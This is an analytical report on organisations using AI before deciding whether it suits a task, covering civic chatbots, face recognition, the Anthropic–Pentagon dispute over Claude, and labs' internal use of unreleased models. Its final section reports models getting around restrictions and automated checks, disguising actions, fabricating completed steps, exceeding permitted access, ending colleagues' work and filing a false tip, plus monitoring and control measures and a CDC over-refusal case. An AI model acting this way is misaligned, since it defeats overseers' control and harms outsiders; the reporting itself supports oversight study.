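In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. Adams acknowledged errors but kept the chatbot online, arguing that technology has to be used in the real world before its faults can be fixed.

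New York City's chatbot failed on basic questions with settled answers, so a city lawyer with a list of 50 of them could probably have found the problem before the launch. A pilot limited to a few hundred businesses would also have done less damage. The chatbot was still online in January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to scrap it. That decision came two years into the pilot and only after a change of government, but exit criteria would have forced it much sooner.

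The pharmacy chain Rite Aid also called its system a pilot. According to a 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It obtained the technology under contracts with two suppliers. When a customer seemed to match someone in Rite Aid's database, store employees received an alert. Employees then followed customers, searched them or told them to leave.

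Rite Aid used the system for the task it had bought it to do. The FTC alleged that the company approved this use without evidence, having neither tested the system's accuracy nor asked its suppliers about it before deployment. One supplier had expressly declined in its contract to guarantee accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

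The company agreed in a settlement not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. If it later uses a similar system, it has to stop whenever it can't control the risks to customers. A buyer could have written such a condition into its own approval at the start.

A government privacy board found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had repeatedly called its airport face recognition programme a "pilot" despite deploying it broadly, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The TSA hadn't yet produced a privacy assessment of the full system.

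### A use that stopped and a product that waited

ICE also retired a résumé screening tool within months of introducing it. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE had labelled the tool high-impact and was still testing it while using it. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent new recruits to ICE offices without proper training, though it isn't clear that this was the same tool. ICE may have retired the tool because it failed its tests or because a round of hiring had ended, so the retirement is weak evidence that a review worked.

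Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, had bought computer vision expertise that it could have used to add face recognition to the cameras. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board. The board reported in June 2019 that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and it was particularly concerned about unequal accuracy across racial groups. Axon announced that it would not sell the feature for the time being.

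Axon's decision was about a product, and a police department would still have had to decide on each use. But Axon had the means to build the feature, examined one purpose for it and decided against it before any officer relied on it. The board could only advise. In 2022 nine of its members resigned after Axon went against their advice and announced plans for a drone carrying a Taser.

Axon could also reverse its refusal whenever it wanted, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on its cameras. Officers on patrol did not see the matches, which staff reviewed later. This form of silent trial let the police learn about errors without stopping people because of them. ICE could have tried something similar with volunteers before asking its officers to scan strangers.

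### Why cases can't show how common the failure is

The table compares the main cases, including how each one became public.

| Case | How the organisation got the system | Who decided on the task | Evidence beforehand | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Through CBP and its supplier | ICE, which instructed its officers to use it | Privacy screening; testing unfinished | A leaked email |
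| Clearview AI trials | Free trials | Often individual officers | Their own experience of the product | Press reports and leaked data |
| MyCity chatbot | Built on Microsoft's AI service | The mayor's administration | Unclear | The launch was public; reporters found the errors |
| Rite Aid | Contracts with two suppliers | The company | No accuracy testing, according to the FTC | Press and a regulator |
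| Axon body cameras | Its own development work | The company, on its board's advice | An outside board's review | Axon announced it |

Cases like these show that organisations sometimes use AI before properly deciding on the task, and that this happens in several ways. They can't show how often it happens, because leaks, reporters and regulators bring some kinds of case to light far more than others. There is no news story when a clerk asks permission, tests a tool and uses it without trouble, and there is usually even less to report when a manager quietly refuses one.

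A count of reported cases could be misleading. Suppose that 10,000 AI uses are under way and that 1,000 of them began without a decision about the task. If reporters learn of 5% of those 1,000 but only 0.1% of the other 9,000, they will write about 50 uses that skipped the decision and nine that did not. Someone who knew only the news would think that about 85% of uses skipped it, when the true figure is 10%.

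The error can also go in the opposite direction, because many unapproved uses probably cause no visible harm and so stay hidden, as the successes do. Police and immigration agencies are also likely to be overrepresented, since advocacy groups watch them closely and can demand their records. Outsiders can request fewer documents from a private employer that misuses a hiring tool.

The Clearview data avoid part of this problem because they cover agencies whether or not anything had gone wrong. Even if every agency on the list were a police force, only about 10% of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States would have had an employee who used the product. That figure comes from one product that was marketed unusually aggressively, and BuzzFeed News could not establish how many of the employees had asked permission first.

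## Military use of Claude and the dispute over permitted uses

In most of the cases so far, one organisation both acquired an AI system and decided what to use it for. The US military's use of Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, divided those roles. Contractors such as Palantir supplied Claude inside their own products, officers chose what to do with it, and Anthropic's contracts set limits on its use, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon came into dispute over two of those limits. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute without having to decide whether Claude was good enough at any military task.

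### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order that dates the first military use to 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These include Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Claude runs inside Maven on classified networks.

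In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of Anthropic's lawsuits. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type after handing it over. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore has only the customer's promise to follow its usage policy.

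Even a vendor's questions about how its technology was used could strain its relationship with the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Pentagon official wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin found it undisputed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

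Security approvals and a Pentagon contract did not settle which tasks Claude was fit for. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified work. A month later, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

Anthropic told the court that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the government did not rebut this. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. This is a form of local validation, and more than many of the civilian agencies described earlier could show. But the public record doesn't include the results or the list of tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested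 Claude on choosing targets.

### Hegseth's January memo

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, plans to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

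Much of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes delays over security authorizations and "test and evaluation and certification". He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning roughly that the military should accept models that don't always do what people intend.

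There is a reasonable case for some of this, because a model would be outdated by the end of a year-long test, and an adversary may not wait. Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, and for field experiments with feedback "within days not years". Learning from use works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as is usually true when staff draft memos, but it is a poor way to find out how often a system selects the wrong building as a target.

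### The two uses Anthropic refused

The negotiations had begun in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform for staff. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already loosened its policy to permit uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

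Anthropic had different reasons for each ban. On autonomous warfare, it mainly argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail. On surveillance, Anthropic argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an analyst can lawfully read a stranger's public posts, but it's less clear that Congress meant to let a machine read everyone's at once.

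Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said publicly that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, bans on these uses would have had little effect on the military in early 2026. The two sides were arguing over who had the authority to prohibit particular uses of Claude.

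### What "any lawful use" leaves open

Suppose an intelligence officer wants Claude to review reports and satellite images and rank 200 buildings as possible targets, with a human approving each strike. The contract with the supplier determines whether the supplier permits this use. Its legality depends on each strike, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that they are hitting a military objective. Claude's fitness for the task depends on how often it would mistake a clinic for a barracks using the images the officer actually has.

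In an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier agrees only that it won't object to lawful uses. A military lawyer still has to determine whether a particular use is lawful, and the clause has no bearing on how often the system makes mistakes. An army can lawfully use an unreliable tool for many purposes, including ones where the mistakes get its own soldiers killed.

Law and fitness overlap when an officer relies on a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, because the officer may not be taking the precautions the law requires. A lawyer reviewing the 200 buildings ought therefore to ask for test results. A department that removes testing as a "blocker" makes it harder to judge whether the officer is taking those precautions.

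Anthropic's own policy had a similar gap. Ranking buildings for a human to approve seems to fall outside both of its bans, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had shown that Claude could do it well.

Suppliers can also stop useful work by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident. Their concern was reasonable, because a commander would not want to discover such a refusal during an operation, but testing the system before use is a way to discover it earlier.

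### The supply-chain designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced the designation.

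The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged their use in different courts. The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In March, Judge Lin blocked the designation made under that statute, along with the wider bans. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the government then removed the label and allowed staff and contractors to keep using Claude. In August, Lin held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

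The newer statute is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's designation under it, two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, and that Anthropic could do this when it trained each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive sabotage in mind and that the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

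That ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

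The Pentagon used an acquisition decision to settle a disagreement about two uses of Claude. It could have kept Claude for translation and logistics and bought another system for the uses Anthropic refused. The court's majority accepted that Hegseth could drop Claude entirely and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". That may be sound procurement law, since a department is free to drop a supplier it distrusts. But deciding task by task would involve roughly that inquiry, and the Pentagon will need to make it for whichever model replaces Claude.

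### Who should decide on military tasks

The Pentagon has a good argument that commanders should make these decisions, because they answer to elected leaders, know the operation, and bear the consequences if a tool fails. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled the company's leaders suggesting that the Pentagon could phone them for an exception in real time. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it would be absurd to expect an officer with missiles in the air to call a supplier for permission.

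But the argument concerns who should decide, and a commander with full authority can still decide without evidence. Anthropic had relevant evidence, at least about autonomous weapons. Manufacturers often tell customers what a product can't safely do, and a crane maker isn't meddling when it specifies a maximum load. Anthropic would have had an even stronger case if it had offered its test results and agreed to lift the ban once the Pentagon's own tests showed that Claude could do the job.

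Anthropic's case on surveillance is weaker in one respect, because Congress should fix the law if it has fallen behind the technology, and it is somewhat odd for a company to do so through its terms of service. But Congress hadn't fixed it, and Anthropic was not obliged to sell its product for a purpose it thought harmful.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks contracts are the wrong place to settle how the military may use AI. They bind only the companies that sign them, and nobody debates them in public. Many AI deals seem to use a flexible type of agreement that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules, so a company has only the protections it negotiated. If the military gets a developer's AI through a contractor such as Palantir, the contractor's agreement with the developer may matter more than the developer's own agreement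 with the Pentagon.

Enforcement is also slow. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that objects to a government action usually has to keep working and seek money later, after the government has acted. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

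OpenAI's deal shows some of these weaknesses. The company negotiated it in a few days and announced it within hours of Anthropic's designation. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that this wording might not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

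OpenAI says its real protection is technical, because it runs the models in its own cloud, monitors them and can block uses. This could work better than a promise, but it isn't clear whether the safeguards or the contract would prevail if the system refused a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests he would want the system to comply.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. She is persuasive about what the military should be allowed to do, but neither a statute nor a contract permitting AI targeting would show that a model was good at it. Contracts may be useful for getting that evidence, since a buyer can demand test results, notice of known failures and the right to run its own trials.

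### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, and the military reportedly went on using Claude. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, writes that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because planners had probably prepared many of them long before and many teams would have worked in parallel. But the pace suggests that checking each target afresh would have taken a very large staff.

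That day two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline blames only AI, which goes further than those findings.

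Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His lack of knowledge is consistent with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. David Petraeus, a retired general with no role in the operation, also believes that a person made the final decision.

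The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reports that the Pentagon still had not published them in late November.

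Nobody has publicly established whether Claude was involved in the recommendation. Maven contains other software, and Claude could have proposed other targets that day without processing this one. It's also unclear what the people who approved the strike looked at, or whether anyone had tested the whole process on sites whose use had changed. Whether such testing was done matters most for the decision to use such a system, because a model can read an old satellite image perfectly and still recommend striking a school. A test of the model alone, on good data, would have missed the problem the officials described.

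### Checks between buying and fielding

The civilian rules on high-impact AI don't cover national security systems, but the Pentagon has older rules that separate buying a weapon from using it. Those rules were written mostly for hardware and largely don't apply to a general-purpose model used for planning or targeting.

Operational testing is the closest thing to a go/no-go gate. By law, a major defence programme can't move past a small first run of production until it completes an initial operational test, in which ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions. A testing director independent of the buyers then reports to Congress on whether the equipment works. Hegseth's board can't waive this statutory requirement, but Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half in 2025.

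The law applies to programmes above a certain cost and is designed for equipment such as tanks, which the military builds in small numbers before it builds thousands. Software has no production run to delay, and the Pentagon can give Claude to three million people as quickly as to one. Congress has also allowed software programmes on a faster purchasing route not to be classed as major programmes. The Pentagon could still choose to test Maven in this way, with Claude inside it, but a licence for the model alone would be unlikely to trigger the requirement.

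The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and they need evidence from realistic tests. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, are exempt if a person supervises them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

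This directive would apply if Claude guided a drone that chose its own targets, but it would not apply to Maven if an officer approves each target, even after only a brief look. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare has about the same scope, so even if Anthropic had won the dispute entirely, the ban would not have covered a system that recommends a school as a target to a tired analyst. The directive is also only a policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it.

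Pentagon policy also requires lawyers to review new weapons before the military acquires them. An international treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, imposes a similar duty on its members, but the United States hasn't ratified it. The lawyers consider whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, for example because nobody can aim it at a military target. A Tomahawk passes easily, and the review doesn't cover the coordinates someone later enters. Some scholars argue that targeting software should count as a "means or method of warfare" under the treaty, but under the American wording a planning tool is probably not a weapon. Lawyers also advise on individual strikes, but they work from the same intelligence as everyone else.

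| Check | When it applies | What officials examine | Does it reach Claude in planning or targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | Before a major programme expands production | Whether troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions | Probably not for the model alone; possibly as part of Maven |
| Directive 3000.09 | Before development and fielding of an autonomous weapon | Reliability, human judgement over force, legality | Not while a person approves each target |
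| Weapons legal review | Before the military acquires a weapon | Whether the weapon is unlawful in itself | Probably not, unless Claude is part of a weapon |
| Tests of each new Claude model | Before operational use, according to Anthropic | Security, and behaviour on realistic prompts | Yes, but the tasks covered are not public |

The tests of each new model are therefore the only check in the table that clearly applies to Claude as officers have used it. They are also the checks most vulnerable to Hegseth's timetable. If the Pentagon fields every new model within 30 days of its release, testers will have at most that long to find out what has changed for every task that matters.

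## Frontier labs and their own unreleased models

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced the model in April 2026. Outsiders rely mainly on what frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, choose to publish about how they decide on such internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described giving staff a new model, finding serious misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed, and then tightening their procedures.

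### Why staff use is a deployment

A lab's engineers can have an unreleased model rewrite training code or analyse experiments, and the company then relies on the results, even if no customer ever uses the model. Kwon and Casper argue that this internal use can also be riskier than public use. Labs often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, because these are more useful for some research. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. A model may also direct other AI systems with little human oversight.

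The decision to let staff use an unreleased model matters more as they hand over more of their work to AI. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Unreleased models help build the next ones, so a decision about staff use can affect products that the public gets much later.

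A lab has good reasons to give some staff a less restricted model. It knows who they are and controls the computers, and a researcher measuring whether a model could assist a cyberattack needs a version that doesn't refuse. But the case for weaker safeguards depends on the task, and it doesn't extend to an engineer tidying up old code.

### What developers said in two surveys

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes a survey of their practices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI did in 2025.

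The institute asked whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad" internal deployment, which it defined as many teams having access for normal use. OpenAI said they came after, while at least one other company said they came before. When the Future of Life Institute asked the same question in 2025, one developer said it had finished the outside tests of hacking, scheming (secretly working against its developers) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment, but not necessarily the others.

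These answers cover only outside tests, so a company that answered "after" may still have tested the model thoroughly itself. A company could also truthfully answer "before" if it commissioned only one small outside test.

The institute also asked what safety testing a model needs before broad internal use. In 2025 the answers ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It wrote that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, even if they were never released. It also wrote that it had no such models.

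By 2026 OpenAI was worried about less capable models too. It told the institute that internal use becomes a concern at the "High" level of cybersecurity capability, because a model that could hack well and work alone for long periods might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI described its monitoring and its plans for more evaluations but didn't choose any of the testing levels on the institute's list, so its answer doesn't show which tests a model must pass before many teams can use it. At least one other developer reported formal rules for internal use that were less strict than its rules for public release.

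OpenAI's 2025 answer is also out of date. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced its first model with a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

Monitoring seems to have improved. In 2025 no developer reported analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, but in 2026 at least one did. OpenAI described a system that reviews its standard internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

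There is less evidence about how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI decide on staff use. The institute found that Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to internal deployment, but that it was unclear who could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It advised Meta to set up audits of its framework. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a deployment decision. These judgements concern written policies, so they don't show what happened when staff first got access to a particular model.

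### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a new model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused their access and later restored it. About two months before publishing this account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff use was limited and monitored, and it exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

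Most of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal evaluation, staff told the model to share its results on a training benchmark only through Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission. After about an hour, it got past restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites and posted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

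In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and told the user so. OpenAI had designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time, but over hours or days a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together lead to something nobody would have approved.

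OpenAI paused internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of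 the safeguards.

This was a go/no-go decision, since OpenAI stopped one use of the model, gathered new evidence and restarted on narrow terms. The evidence for restarting is hard to judge from outside, because OpenAI didn't publish how many staff had access, how long the pause lasted or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. The replay also used the kind of failures that OpenAI had designed the safeguards to catch, so it is weak evidence about how they handle new kinds of failure. When the monitor pauses a session, the person who decides whether to continue is often the one who wants the job finished.

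The episode also shows that a Critical rating would have been a poor trigger for internal safeguards. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September, well after this one had got past its restrictions.

### Mythos Preview's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic came close to treating a finished model as an approved one. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, staff could previously use early versions of a model as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready, including in coding tools that let a model act with some independence. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was capable enough to need a further check, so it added a 24-hour review before staff could use the model in such tools. Only a small testing group had access during the review.

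Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They used simulated conversations to look for misbehaviour and tested whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and monitored the model's responses, which resembles a silent trial. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before they lifted the block.

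The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They did find that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes fabricated steps it hadn't completed. Staff got access on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model published internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it ended every similar evaluation colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them. Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions.

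The review missed the worst behaviour partly because it didn't test enough long working sessions. Very long sessions are hard to simulate convincingly with automated testers, and a small group of users can't reproduce everything a whole company does with a model. The one-day limit also pushed reviewers towards looking for blatant failures.

A short review can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic estimates that early versions broke a rule and tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, a review of 10,000 interactions would have about a 90% chance of finding no examples. With 100,000 interactions, that chance would still be about 37%.

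Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" and plans to repeat it for future models. The review was clearly better than the old practice. But when the company approved widespread use, it had the least evidence about long, independent sessions, which worried it most. As Anthropic describes it, the review also controlled access to a set of tools and did not distinguish between the tasks that staff might do with them.

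Outsiders had no published assessment of Mythos Preview during those six weeks. The most capable model in Anthropic's most recent risk report was an older one, Claude Opus 4.6.

### When a test reaches the real world

A test can become a deployment if the model can act on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

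Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe failures. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind a fee or an access control. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal. In most of the cases, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's long-running model did.

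Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information on one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

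Anthropic had already released Haiku 4.5, a small model, to the public, so a stricter review of unreleased models would not have prevented this. Somebody needed to decide whether any model should fill in forms on random live websites.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This blunt measure will probably make some tests less realistic, but it protects outsiders who never agreed to take part. Anthropic can restore access for particular tests once it has better controls.

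### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover internal use. Kwon and Casper analysed the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions nearly identical. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". This comes close to a legal go/no-go gate, although the developer itself makes the decision.

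The European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wide internal use | Review risk assessments before "extensive" use | The same | Assess serious risks throughout the model's life |
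| Routine information for regulators | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | The same | General description of the safety process; detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | Serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |

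Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules. One is that neither state defines "extensive" use, so a company can't be sure when a trial among staff becomes a regulated use. Anthropic describes its early use of Mythos Preview as widespread, which would probably qualify. Use by OpenAI's limited group of users might not.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development doesn't qualify for the exemption. They also argue that connecting an internal model to a working system usually counts legally as putting it on the market. That is hard to reconcile with their expectation that regulators will get only general descriptions of internal models because detailed reports aren't due until a model goes on the market.

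Another gap is that companies assess their models at particular moments, although internal models can keep changing. Each lab decides for itself which changes are big enough to require a new assessment. The quarterly summaries help, but Mythos Preview went from first staff use to public announcement in about half a quarter. Even a model headed for release can change after testing. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and release.

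Regulators still have little information about internal models, which don't attract the complaints, news coverage and independent research that public products do. The state laws give regulators summaries but not the underlying test data. New York makes developers register but doesn't require them to list their internal models. California protects some employees who report safety concerns, while New York's law has no such provision. A federal bill from 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first need to know which developer to ask.

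The laws also leave out many smaller harms because they focus on catastrophes. The definition Anthropic uses to comply with such rules lists, as examples, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A false murder tip or a colleague's lost experiment is far less harmful, so the state rules on internal use would do little to prevent either.

### Limited use or testing first

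OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited use, monitor it closely and be ready to stop. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

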